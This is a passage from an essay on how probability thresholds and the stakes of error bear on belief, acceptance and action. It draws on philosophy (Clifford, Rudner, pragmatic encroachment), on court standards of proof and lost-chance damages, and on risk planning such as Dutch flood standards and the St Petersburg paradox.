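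A higher threshold still takes no account of the size of the loss. An orchard owner who can protect a crop for 2 percent of its value should do so when the chance of a killing frost is 4 percent, but with a 95 percent threshold the owner would believe there will be no frost. With a 99 percent threshold, a householder would dismiss a 0.5 percent chance of a £100,000 fire, even if a £100 precaution would reliably prevent it.

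Someone can have excellent grounds for a belief and still be right not to act on it. In an example by Jonathan Roorda, a person fully and correctly believes that Millard Fillmore was the 13th President of the United States. They could sensibly refuse a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million dollars if he wasn't. With a credence of 99.99 percent, they would lose about $99 on average by accepting, and the bet is worth taking only if they are more than 99.9999 percent sure. If losing cost one dollar instead of a million, they should accept the bet without looking him up.

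## Do the stakes limit what may be taken for granted?

Someone who refuses to bet a million dollars that Millard Fillmore was president has stopped taking that for granted. They can't treat every belief this way, because nearly all their beliefs are slightly uncertain and there are far too many to check. The best argument for setting unlikely possibilities aside is that people with limited time must treat most things as settled to reason at all.

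In *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, Ross and Schroeder (2011) give the example of Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a rented DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him to the shop on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he would pay a $5 fine. The Broadway train would cost him $2 + 0.5 × $5 = $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

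Renzo has ignored the chance that the fare has changed, that the Broadway train is running late, or that someone will mug him on the way. All of these are possible, but if he considered everything that might happen, he wouldn't be able to choose a train before the shop closed. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, accepted that people using his theory would have to treat some uncertain consequences as certain.

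The loss of accuracy can be small. Staffel (2019), in *How Do Beliefs Simplify Reasoning?*, imagines someone who wants to know how likely it is to rain during a tennis match but can't remember where the match is:

| City | Chance that the match is there | Chance of rain there |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 48 percent | 70 percent |
| Boston | 48 percent | 90 percent |
| Los Angeles | 4 percent | 10 percent |

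The full calculation gives 0.48 × 0.7 + 0.48 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1, or a 77.2 percent chance of rain. Someone who rules out Los Angeles and treats the other two cities as equally likely can average 70 and 90 in their head and get 80 percent. The difference affects whether they bring an umbrella only if their threshold for bringing one is between 77.2 and 80 percent. Ruling out Los Angeles would be much riskier when booking a flight to the match.

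Even ruling out Los Angeles takes some work, because the chances of New York and Boston then have to rise from 48 to 50 percent each. Adjusting many connected beliefs consistently in this way can take as much effort as the shortcut was supposed to save. Staffel concludes that people must use rougher methods, which can leave their beliefs slightly inconsistent.

None of this supports taking a claim for granted just because it is more likely than not. Even if the Broadway train had a 60 percent chance of stopping where Renzo wants to get off, it would cost him $4 on average, a dollar more than the express. Ross and Schroeder argue that relying on claims with so little evidence for them would usually do more harm than good. There may be harmless exceptions, but looking for them would use up the time the shortcut saves.

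### Acceptance without belief

In 1992 the philosophers Michael Bratman and L. Jonathan Cohen each argued that taking a claim for granted, which they called acceptance, is different from believing it. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, Cohen describes belief as a feeling that people have passively and acceptance as a policy that they actively adopt. In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman stresses that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim for one decision but not for another.

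*The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction* (Lynch, 2022) collects examples from this literature. A lawyer may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that a client is innocent while privately thinking him guilty. A juror may believe something they heard outside court but disregard it when deciding the verdict. A judge who acquits a man of fraud because the evidence falls short of the required standard may still refuse to invest in his next business.

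People can also accept that things will go badly when they think things will probably go well. Bratman describes someone planning a construction project who knows only a range of possible prices for each subcontractor. To avoid running out of money halfway through, he takes it for granted that every price will be at the top of its range. If someone offered him a bet on the total cost, he would use a lower figure. Bratman also mentions a driver on a narrow, winding road who assumes at each blind turn that a car is coming, even though there probably isn't one.

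So the practical need to take things for granted is no reason to assume the good outcome. Driving slowly around a bend takes only a few extra seconds, so assuming the worst is sensible there. The builder's method is more questionable. Suppose six subcontractors each quote between £10,000 and £20,000, every price in that range is equally likely, and the prices are independent. The builder assumes a total of £120,000. If he has £110,000, he will split the project in two, though the chance that the total will exceed £110,000 is only 1 in 720. Real building prices tend to rise together, which makes a very high total more likely than this. Still, if splitting the project is expensive, he should calculate the chance of going over budget instead of assuming the worst.

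Lynch argues that how harmful a mistake would be influences what people accept more than what they believe. In an example he discusses from Alfred Mele, the CIA suspects an employee, Gordon, of being a double agent. Gordon's colleagues may think he is probably innocent and still treat him as guilty, because trusting a spy would be dangerous. They can justify precautions such as locking a filing cabinet without changing their estimate of the probability that he is a spy.

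### The shipowner's two faults

In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford (1877) tells the story of a shipowner who is about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. He worries that she may not be seaworthy and thinks perhaps he should have her overhauled, which would be expensive. But he talks himself out of it by reasoning that she has survived many voyages and storms, so she will survive this one too. He trusts in Providence and stops suspecting the builders. The ship sinks, everyone on board dies, and he collects the insurance money.

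The owner had some evidence, but it was weaker than he thought. Suppose the ship had completed 50 voyages. If it had a 3 percent chance of sinking on each one, it had about a 22 percent chance of surviving them all (0.97^50), so its record could not rule out a risk of that size. The ship was also getting older, and only owners whose ships survive the early voyages can make this argument.

The owner's first fault was how he came to believe the ship was safe. He had reason to investigate, but he talked himself out of his doubts instead. Clifford says that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to that belief on the evidence he had.

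His other fault was to risk the emigrants' lives on that belief. Suppose he had commissioned a thorough, honest inspection and learned that the ship had a 97 percent chance of arriving safely. Nobody could then accuse him of wishful thinking, but with 300 people on board, the expected number of deaths would still be nine. If a refit would reduce the chance of sinking to 1 percent, it would save six lives on average, and he would need a very good reason not to pay for it. A man who deceives himself in the same way about a rowing boat and takes it out alone on a shallow pond has the first fault but risks little more than getting wet.

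Clifford considered the objection that the owner's action was wrong, not his belief. He agreed that even an owner who was certain of his ship should have her examined when so many lives depended on her. But he denied that belief and action could be judged entirely separately, because someone who is already convinced, or wants to be, can't investigate as fairly as someone in doubt. In January 1877, The Spectator called the shipowner a poor example of the wickedness of credulity. The story makes Clifford's case look easier than it is, because the owner stood to save money by believing the ship was safe, and other people would die if he was wrong.

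### Rudner and Jeffrey

In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists, like shipowners, can't ignore the consequences of a belief and consider only the evidence. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so scientists who accept one must decide that the evidence for it is strong enough. He argued that the evidence must be stronger when a mistake would be worse. We should want to be very confident before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but we can accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on much weaker evidence. Scientists therefore have to make ethical judgments as part of their work. This is usually called the argument from inductive risk. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument from Inductive Risk*, traces the name to Carl Hempel, who used "inductive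 risk" to mean the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A single hypothesis can affect many decisions, and being wrong can do more harm in some than in others. If a chemical is 99 percent likely to be harmless, that might be good enough for someone painting a fence but not for someone treating a city's drinking water, and a chemist who simply declares it safe makes the decision for both of them.

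The weather forecasts described earlier support Jeffrey's view, since users did better when they could apply their own thresholds to a probability. A scientist who can give a probability should therefore usually do so.

But scientists have to take things for granted to work out a probability too. The chemist assumes that the instruments were working, that nobody mixed up the samples, and that earlier researchers reported their results honestly. Like Renzo, she can't include every possible error in her calculation. How many she should check for depends partly on how much harm a wrong answer would do, so Rudner's point applies to the assumptions behind her figure even if she never declares the chemical safe. Rudner had anticipated a reply like Jeffrey's, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that it is the right one. Someone on Jeffrey's side can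 answer that being 99 percent confident of something is not the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. That answer works for the scientist's state of mind, but she still relies on assumptions about instruments and samples.

In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. These scientists have to report their results in a particular form, which may not match what they think. If an adviser must choose between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and her estimate is close to the border, she has to consider which mistake would be worse. Reporting a number reduces this problem, and listing the main assumptions lets other people challenge them.

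### Do higher stakes take away knowledge?

Some philosophers think the stakes affect what people know or may believe, as well as what they should do. This view is called pragmatic encroachment. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defended it in 2002 with two versions of a story about a train. In one, a passenger going from Boston to Providence for a relaxing break idly asks a stranger whether the train stops at the small stations along the way. The stranger says yes, because the ticket office told him so. The passenger now seems to know that the train will stop at them. In the other version, the passenger's career depends on getting to Foxboro, one of those stations, as soon as possible. The passenger overhears the same answer but ought to check it. Fantl and McGrath conclude that the second passenger does not know that the train stops there, despite having the same evidence as the first.

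Ross and Schroeder give a similar example about food. Hannah has made three sandwiches and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. Sarah can recognise the tuna but can't tell the other two apart by looking. If a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah can point to the sandwich on the right and say what it is. But if the sandwich is for her nephew, who has a peanut allergy that could kill him, she should give him the tuna, even if he would slightly prefer almond butter. It then seems natural to say that she doesn't know which of the other two is which.

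The argument for pragmatic encroachment is roughly:

1. If Sarah knows that the sandwich on the right is almond butter, she can reasonably rely on this when deciding what to do.
2. If she can reasonably rely on it, she can reasonably act as if it were true.
3. Acting as if it were true means giving her nephew the sandwich on the right, which would be unreasonable.
4. So she doesn't know that it is almond butter.

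Purists, who think that knowledge depends on evidence and not on the stakes, reject the first step. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Pragmatic Encroachment* (2026) gives their reply that Sarah still knows which sandwich is free of peanuts, because her evidence hasn't changed, but she should now act differently. On this view, the danger to her nephew is a reason not to hand him the sandwich, but it is the wrong kind of reason to change her mind about what is in it.

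If pragmatic encroachment is right, Sarah seems to get her knowledge back when the nephew goes home and the friend arrives, even though she has learned nothing about the sandwiches. Purists avoid this odd consequence, but they have to explain why it sounds so strange to say, "I know this sandwich is safe for you, but I'm not giving it to you because it might kill you." They may reply that saying "I know" suggests other people can rely on the claim, so saying it here would be misleading even if it were true. Other philosophers, including Keith DeRose, think the standard for "know" changes with the context in which someone uses the word.

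People who accept pragmatic encroachment also disagree about how it works. One explanation is that believing a claim means having a high enough credence in it to act as if it were true. Ross and Schroeder attribute this view to Brian Weatherson and Dorit Ganson and, with some hesitation, to Fantl and McGrath. The required credence rises with the stakes, whereas the Lockean thesis, as described earlier, applies a single threshold whatever the stakes. In both versions of the story, Sarah might have a credence of 0.99 that the sandwich is almond butter, but believe it only when her friend is visiting.

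Ross and Schroeder object that beliefs would then come and go too easily. They imagine Stella, who is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it for a penny. If believing something required being confident enough to act on it in every situation she faced, Stella would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her the bet. They think a belief is instead an automatic tendency to treat a claim as true when reasoning. On their view, people can override this tendency when a mistake would have serious consequences, so Stella can keep her belief and still turn down the bet.

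Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025) propose in *A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment* that evidence sometimes permits more than one attitude to a claim, and that practical considerations can then help settle which to take.

### When a possibility can be left out

These philosophers disagree about what Sarah knows and believes, but they can all agree that she should give her nephew the tuna and that she needn't worry about a mix-up when her friend is visiting. In both cases, the test is whether considering a mix-up would change what she should do. If it wouldn't, she can safely ignore it.

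We can write this test as a formula. Suppose Sarah prefers option A to option B when she ignores some possibility. Let D be how much better A is than B if the possibility turns out to be false, and M how much worse A is than B if it turns out to be true. As with the doctor's treatment threshold, she can ignore the possibility as long as its probability, x, is low enough:

x < D/(D + M)

Suppose Sarah's nephew would get £1 more enjoyment from almond butter than from tuna, and she counts his death as a loss of £2 million. She can ignore the possibility that Hannah mixed up the sandwiches only if its probability is below about 1 in 2 million. A credence of 0.99 in Hannah's account isn't nearly enough. For the friend, a mix-up would mean only a disappointing lunch. If the disappointment would be as great as the extra enjoyment of almond butter over tuna, Sarah can ignore any chance of a mix-up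 below one half.

Some possibilities are safe to ignore even if they are likely, because the same option is best either way. Ross and Schroeder consider a 1 in 10,000 chance that the station's scanner will reject Renzo's ticket, whichever train he takes, and make him buy another. This raises the average cost of the Broadway train from $4.50 to $4.5002 and that of the express from $3 to $3.0003. Even if the scanner were certain to reject his ticket, the costs would be $6.50 and $6, so he should still take the express and can ignore the scanner however likely a rejection is.

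Weatherson uses much the same test to define belief. On his theory, you believe a claim when taking it as given would not change your preferences between the relevant options. Ross and Schroeder show that the theory has trouble with claims that don't affect any decision. For example, an American penny may have a 50.05 percent chance of landing heads. On Weatherson's theory, someone who knows this would apparently have to believe that the next one tossed by a Lithuanian xylophonist will land heads, though they could surely have no opinion either way. This is a good objection to the theory as an account of belief, but it doesn't count against using the test to decide what to ignore, since wrongly ignoring a possibility does no harm when it has no bearing on the choice.

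The test is less safe when people apply it to one possibility at a time. Suppose option A is £10 better than option B if nothing goes wrong, and £1,000 worse if something does. The limit is then 10/1,010, or about 1 percent. If five things could go wrong, each with a 0.5 percent chance, and no two can happen together, each falls below the limit. Someone who dismisses each danger separately will therefore choose A, even though the total chance of trouble is 2.5 percent, which makes B the better choice.

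### Knowing what to leave out

It seems that people must consider a possibility to find out whether it would change their choice, which is the work they were trying to avoid. Staffel points out that using an expected-utility calculation to decide which possibilities to leave out would defeat the purpose of leaving them out. She notes that researchers in artificial intelligence face a closely related difficulty called the frame problem. A reasoning system has to find what is relevant to a task without checking everything it has stored.

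Ross and Schroeder explain why more reasoning can't solve this. Suppose Renzo always reasoned about what to ignore before ignoring it. He would have to ignore some things in that reasoning too, so he would need to reason about those first, and so on without end. If he tried to avoid this by ignoring nothing at first, he would never finish that first stage. So people must ignore some possibilities automatically.

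This is why Ross and Schroeder think that automatic beliefs need an override. Staffel gives an everyday example. You tell a friend that you will take the bus and arrive at six. She mentions that it would be very bad if you were late, and you start to consider that the bus might be delayed. Her remark draws your attention to how bad a mistake would be, so you can see without calculating anything that you should stop assuming the bus will be on time.

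But this override works only if something draws attention to the danger. Sarah knows about her nephew's allergy, but a host who has never met him may not think to ask. People can also stop thinking about a danger after a long run of safe experiences, even though it is as great as ever. This seems to have happened with drivers who didn't wear seatbelts. People's automatic sense of what they can ignore is least reliable for rare, severe losses, because they have so little experience to correct it.

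Rules can help with this. Ross and Schroeder suggest judging beliefs by whether they come from procedures that strike a good balance between saving effort and reaching good decisions. The same idea can apply to what people check. A restaurant may require its waiters to ask every customer about allergies. Whoever wrote the rule had to consider the danger, but the waiters don't have to work out at each table whether it is worth asking. The rule's writer didn't need to consider every possibility either. They could start with a rough rule and improve it when it failed, but a failure could kill a customer, so it would be better to copy a rule from restaurants with more experience.

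People can also make a rough check to decide whether to look further into a possibility, without knowing its exact probability or including it in a full calculation. Renzo may not know how likely it is that the fare has gone up, but he can see that a rise of a few cents would not matter. If a mistake could cost at most £5, its expected loss can't be more than £5, whatever its probability. Sarah can see just as quickly that a mistake about her nephew's sandwich could be fatal, and that she has a harmless alternative.

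A rough check doesn't help with a danger nobody has thought of. People can't be expected to consider every such danger, and may not be to blame if they miss one. But Clifford's shipowner doesn't have this excuse, because he had already thought that the ship might sink, knew how to find out more, and put his effort into forgetting the danger.

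## What probability do courts and public bodies require before acting?

If the drowned emigrants' families had sued Clifford's shipowner, a court would have had to decide whether he knew his ship was unsafe. In civil cases, which are mostly disputes over money, English and Australian courts decide what happened "on the balance of probabilities", and American courts by a "preponderance of the evidence". Both phrases mean that the person making a claim must show it is more likely true than not. The US Supreme Court unanimously applied this standard to a dispute over overtime pay in January 2025 (SCOTUSblog, *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera*). According to HR Dive, Justice Brett Kavanaugh explained that stricter standards are reserved for rare cases, or for those where a statute or the Constitution requires one.

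Once a civil court finds a fact in this way, it treats the fact as certain. In *Lessons in Mathematics*, a speech he gave as Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, Niall (2025) describes this as turning the uncertain into the certain. A claimant whose story has a 51 percent chance of being true gets full compensation, and one whose story has a 49 percent chance gets nothing. Civil courts therefore openly take step 2 of the "most likely fine" argument, at least when deciding what has already happened.

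### Why one half?

In *Some Questions of Proof and Probability*, Leggatt (2023), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, gives the usual justification for the civil standard of proof. If a claimant's story is true, she has a right to the money, and if it is false, the defendant has a right to keep it. Leggatt therefore thinks fairness requires the two sides to share the risk of a mistake equally.

In criminal cases the two mistakes are not equally bad. *The Uncertainty of Proof* sets out a formula for juries. Let Di be the harm of convicting an innocent person and Dg the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If P is the probability of guilt, the jury should convict when:

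P > 1/(1 + Dg/Di)

This has the same form as the doctor's treatment threshold. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which sounds like this ratio. But courts do not give juries a percentage for "beyond reasonable doubt", as Niall explains.

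The civil threshold is one half for the same reason as for the trip to the café. That reason is weaker when one side has more to lose. An injured worker who wrongly loses a claim may lose her home, while wrongly paying it would hardly affect the insurer. In a 1938 Australian case that Niall quotes, Justice Owen Dixon said that how readily a court may be satisfied of a fact depends partly on the consequences of finding it. Australian judges expect stronger evidence for a serious allegation, though they still call the standard the balance of probabilities.

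A court also has to decide whether the defendant must pay, whereas a weather forecaster can announce a 60 percent chance of rain and leave others to decide what to do about it. If the evidence is too poor to support a finding either way, the side that had to prove the fact loses.

Leggatt illustrates this with the *Popi M*, a ship that sank in calm Mediterranean water. The owners blamed a collision with a submarine, which their insurance would have covered. The insurers blamed wear and tear, which it would not have covered. The trial judge thought a submarine collision extremely improbable, but he accepted it because he had practically ruled out the insurers' explanation. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, overruled him. He could have found that the owners had not proved their case, because even if a submarine was the best guess, it was not necessarily more likely than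 not.

Treating a probable fact as certain can also mislead a court that must decide several facts in a row. In another case that Leggatt discusses, a nurse thought that someone had turned off a sick baby's oxygen. The judge, Nicholas Mostyn, supposed for the sake of argument that there was a 55 percent chance that the tap had been off. If it had, there was a 60 percent chance that a student nurse had turned it off by accident and a 40 percent chance that the mother had done it deliberately. A court that took the first fact as certain would blame the student nurse, even though the chance that she did it was only 0.55 × 0.6, or 33 percent. Leggatt accepts this reasoning but would avoid the numbers, because judges can seldom measure the strength of evidence so precisely.

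### Compensation for lost chances

Courts often treat uncertainty about the future differently from uncertainty about the past. In *Davies v Taylor* (1972), the House of Lords considered a claim by a woman whose husband had died in a road accident caused by another driver. She had left him five weeks earlier. He wanted her back, but she had refused, and he had told his solicitor to start divorce proceedings. She could claim for the loss of his financial support only if she might have returned to him.

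The trial judge had required Mrs Davies to show that a reconciliation was more likely than not. Lord Reid thought this was the wrong test. He said that nobody can prove a future event will happen, so a court can only estimate the chance. He imagined one widow with a 60 percent chance of returning to her husband and another with a 40 percent chance. If each would have received £100,000 had she been living with her husband, the first should get £60,000 and the second £40,000. Under the balance of probabilities test, the first would get the full £100,000 and the second nothing. Mrs Davies still lost, because the court thought her chance of a reconciliation was speculative rather than substantial.

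The High Court of Australia took the same approach in *Malec v JC Hutton* (1990). Malec caught brucellosis, an infection carried by livestock, while working at a meatworks, and became mentally ill as a result. A lower court refused him compensation for the later years because a bad back would probably have made him ill anyway. The High Court held that he should be compensated for those years, with a reduction for the chance that his back would have had the same effect. Niall reports that the High Court said courts should take such chances into account unless they were, say, below 1 percent or above 99 percent. So a court might ignore a 0.5 percent chance of losing £1 million, although the expected loss is £5,000, but should not ignore a 30 percent chance merely because it is less than half.

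English courts have been warier of percentages. *Lost chance claim* summarises a 1995 case against a firm of solicitors, in which Lord Justice Stuart-Smith thought it unhelpful to put figures on the limits. He said instead that the chance must be real or substantial.

Courts do not value every lost chance in this way. According to *McGregor on Damages* (2009), courts use the balance of probabilities to decide whether the defendant caused a loss, and chances to decide how much the loss is worth. This distinction can produce harsh results. In *Hotson v East Berkshire Area Health Authority* (1987), a 13-year-old boy injured his hip in a fall, and a hospital failed to diagnose the injury for five days. Prompt treatment would have given him a 25 percent chance of avoiding permanent disability. The trial judge awarded him a quarter of full compensation, £11,500, but the House of Lords overturned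 the award. There was a 75 percent chance that the fall alone had made the disability inevitable, and because that was more likely than not, the court treated it as certain.

Under this rule, a hospital that repeatedly deprived patients of a 25 percent chance of recovery would never have to compensate them. If it made this mistake with 100 patients, and full compensation for each disability was £46,000, it would cause about 25 disabilities, worth £1.15 million in compensation, and pay nothing. If prompt treatment would have given each patient a 75 percent chance of recovery, the hospital would cause about 75 disabilities and owe compensation for 100.

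In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), the House of Lords reconsidered the rule. A doctor's mistake had delayed a man's cancer treatment by nine months, reducing his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42 to 25 percent. By three votes to two, the court again refused compensation. Baroness Hale argued that almost any claim about an outcome could become a claim about a chance. Patients whose doctors had probably harmed them would still expect full compensation, while those whose doctors had probably not harmed them would now get something too. If courts instead reduced everyone's compensation in proportion, many patients who now recover in full would get less. Trials would also need more expert evidence, and settlements would be harder to reach.

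These objections are reasonable, especially for small claims, where working out the exact chance could cost more than the chance was worth. But they concern the cost and predictability of running a legal system, not whether a 42 percent chance of survival is worth anything to a patient.

### Refugees and children at risk

Some legal decisions are made while the harm can still be prevented. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987) is about a 38-year-old Nicaraguan woman who had overstayed her permission to visit the United States. Her brother had been imprisoned and tortured in Nicaragua for his political activities. She said the governing Sandinistas knew the two had fled together and would torture her too if she returned.

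Under American law, Cardoza-Fonseca could ask for withholding of deportation, which would stop the government from sending her to Nicaragua, or for asylum, which could lead to permanent residence. In *INS v. Stevic*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1984) had unanimously held that withholding required a "clear probability of persecution", meaning that persecution was more likely than not. The immigration judge applied that test to both of her requests and refused them.

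The U.S. Supreme Court held that asylum applicants do not have to show that persecution is more likely than not. That test applied to withholding of deportation, which covered people whose life or freedom "would be threatened", while asylum was open to anyone with a "well-founded fear of persecution". Justice Stevens wrote that someone can have a well-founded fear of an event that has less than a 50 percent chance of happening. He quoted the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen's example of a country where the authorities kill every tenth man or send him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped from there would plainly have a well-founded fear of going back.

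The justices also relied on the law's history. Congress had taken the phrase from a United Nations agreement on refugees, whose drafters required only a good reason for the fear. Congress had also rejected a Senate proposal to limit asylum to people who qualified for withholding. Stevens wrote that the UN definition did not allow officials to refuse someone because they had only a 10 percent chance of "being shot, tortured, or otherwise persecuted". He did not make 10 percent the threshold, and the court left immigration officials and judges in later cases to work out how large the chance must be.

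The government thought it odd that asylum, the more generous protection, should be easier to qualify for. The court replied that people who met the test for withholding had a right to it, while the Attorney General could still refuse asylum to people who qualified. This explains how the two rules fit together, but it doesn't justify the stricter one. Someone with a 40 percent chance of being killed at home could still be deported if an official refused asylum. In *Stevic* and *Cardoza-Fonseca* the justices were interpreting what Congress had written, not deciding which threshold would be best.

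Discretion can lead to inconsistent decisions. *Refugee Roulette* (2007), a study of American asylum decisions, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another in the same court to 88 percent. The judges may have disagreed about how much danger was enough to justify asylum, and also about which applicants were telling the truth. A "more likely than not" test would not have removed disagreement about the applicants' truthfulness.

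Congress kept both tests when it rewrote much of American immigration law in 1996, but it also gave most applicants only a year after arriving to apply for asylum. Those who miss the deadline may have to rely on withholding, which requires them to show that persecution is more likely than not. Two people in the same danger can therefore face different thresholds because one of them applied late.

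English courts also use a threshold below one half to protect children. Under the Children Act 1989, a court can place a child in care if the child is "likely" to suffer significant harm. The House of Lords decided in *Re H* (1995) that "likely" means a real possibility that nobody could sensibly ignore given how serious the harm would be. In that case, a 15-year-old girl had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse, and the local council wanted to protect her three younger sisters. The trial judge thought there was a real possibility that she was telling the truth, but was not satisfied that it was more likely than not.

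The Lords held, by three votes to two, that the judge had to disregard her allegation when assessing the danger to her sisters. A modest chance of future harm could be enough for a court to act, but only if it rested on past facts that were more likely true than not. The majority did not want parents to lose their children on mere suspicion. The drawback is that if an allegation has a 40 percent chance of being true, the court must assess the other children's safety as if it were false.

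### The price of a precaution

After an accident, a court may have to decide whether the defendant should have guarded against something very unlikely. The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, then hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving nobody aboard.

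Hand said that this depended on the burden of taking the precaution, B, the probability that the barge would break loose, P, and the injury that would result, L. Failing to take the precaution is negligent if:

B < PL

This is the cost-loss rule that forecasters use. If keeping someone aboard cost $10 a day and losing the barge would cost $25,000, the owner should have paid whenever the daily chance of losing it was above 1 in 2,500. These figures are invented, and Hand used none. He decided that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours because the harbour was so busy in wartime. Two years later he admitted that courts rarely have numbers to put into the formula, and that the probability is especially hard to estimate.

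Even so, under the formula, "it probably won't happen" is not a defence. A court can decide on the balance of probabilities that a barge was unattended, and then decide that a 1 in 1,000 danger was large enough to make this negligent. The balance of probabilities is the standard for deciding what the owner did, so it doesn't prevent the court from deciding that the owner should have guarded against a much less likely accident.

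British judges reach similar results without an equation. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman on a road outside the ground. Batsmen had hit balls that far only about six times in 30 years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. But in a 1966 case about a ship that spilled oil into Sydney Harbour, Lord Reid said that a reasonable person would ignore even a small risk only for a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. The crew could have stopped the spill at no cost, so the slight chance of a fire was enough to make the ship's operators liable.

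### Planning for the worst that is plausible

Military planners plan for more than the most likely outcome. Intelligence officers in the American and other NATO armies describe the enemy's most likely course of action and, separately, its most dangerous one. A commander may base the main plan on the first and prepare a variation for the second. Suppose there is a 70 percent chance that the enemy will attack along a northern road and a 30 percent chance that it will attack a southern bridge that carries all the army's supplies. The commander can put most of the troops in the north and still leave enough at the bridge to hold it until help arrives, whereas planning only for the likelier attack would leave the bridge undefended.

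This method does not give a probability for either course of action, and the most dangerous one may be too unlikely to justify many troops. The commander still has to weigh its likelihood against the resources needed to defend against it. But the officers have at least described the danger, so it won't be overlooked just because something else is more likely.

British civil planners use a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of a risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. In the pandemic scenario in the government's 2023 *National Risk Register*, half the population falls ill and up to 840,000 people die. The register put the chance of this at between 5 and 25 percent over five years. Such a pandemic would probably not happen, but the expected number of deaths was between 42,000 and 210,000. Hospitals and councils can use the scenario to judge how many beds, mortuary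 places and spare staff they might need.

People can easily mistake such a scenario for a forecast, and planning for only one can leave a country unprepared for others. The official inquiry into Britain's response to COVID-19 found in 2024 that, before 2020, the government had prepared mainly for a severe influenza pandemic and had concentrated on coping with the deaths instead of preventing them. The inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios. Planning for a bad outcome can be useful, but assuming that it will happen in one particular way repeats the mistake of the rescuers who assume that the miners are in shaft A.

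Dutch flood law sets explicit probabilities. Under standards introduced in 2017, each stretch of the main flood defences has a target yearly chance of flooding between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000, depending mostly on how many people a flood would kill and how much damage it would do. The economic part of the calculation again compares costs with losses. The government aims for all the main defences to meet the standards by 2050.

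Someone who lived for 80 years behind a dike with a 1 in 300 yearly chance of failing would have about a 23 percent chance of seeing a flood, compared with less than 0.1 percent if the dike's yearly chance of failing were 1 in 100,000. A purely economic rule could leave people in thinly populated areas with very little protection, so the standards are also meant to keep the yearly chance of dying in a flood to no more than 1 in 100,000 for everyone behind the main defences. A 1 in 300 chance of flooding meets this limit only if a flood would kill no more than about 0.3 percent of the people living there, after allowing for evacuation.

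## When is a risk small enough to ignore?

Most people who live behind a dike with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each year never think about it, and it would be odd to call them reckless. Perhaps there is a probability below which people may ignore any outcome, however bad. Regulators and philosophers call this a de minimis threshold, after a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

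Whether Sarah could ignore the chance of a sandwich mix-up depended on who was going to eat the sandwiches. If there is a de minimis threshold, however, people can ignore any chance of disaster below it, whatever the stakes, without calculating the expected loss. Such a threshold is also the most promising way to repair the "most likely fine" argument, because it replaces "more likely than not" with "almost certain".

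### The case for a cut-off

The idea began with a game of chance. The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed it in 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer simplified it in 1728. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins 1 coin if that happens on the first toss, 2 if it happens on the second, 4 on the third, and so on, doubling each time. The expected winnings are:

1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

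This sum grows without limit, so someone who cared only about expected winnings should pay any price to play. Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins. The puzzle is now called the St Petersburg paradox because his cousin Daniel published a solution in the journal of that city's academy.

Nicolaus gave his own solution in a letter of February 1714, translated in *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", even if they would pay a great deal. The philosopher Bradley Monton defended the same rule in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He named it Nicolausian discounting, which means setting very small probabilities to zero before comparing expected values.

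Cramer instead thought that sums beyond about 17 million coins would give him no more pleasure than 17 million, and on that assumption the game is worth only 13 coins. Bernoulli replied that people refuse to pay 20 coins because they feel sure of losing, not because they have thought about what they would do with millions. Cramer answered that he could at least ask himself how much money he could use, but could never work out how small a probability must be to count as zero. Defenders of probability cut-offs still struggle with this objection.

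But Cramer's solution works less well when the stakes are lives instead of coins. In Smith's version of a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says he will order a nuclear strike if you refuse. You think there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth. If the strike would kill 5 billion people, keeping the wallet leads to five deaths on average, so by expected utility you should hand it over. If you think one in a billion is far too high, he can threaten something worse. Smith thinks you may surely keep your wallet, whatever the stranger threatens.

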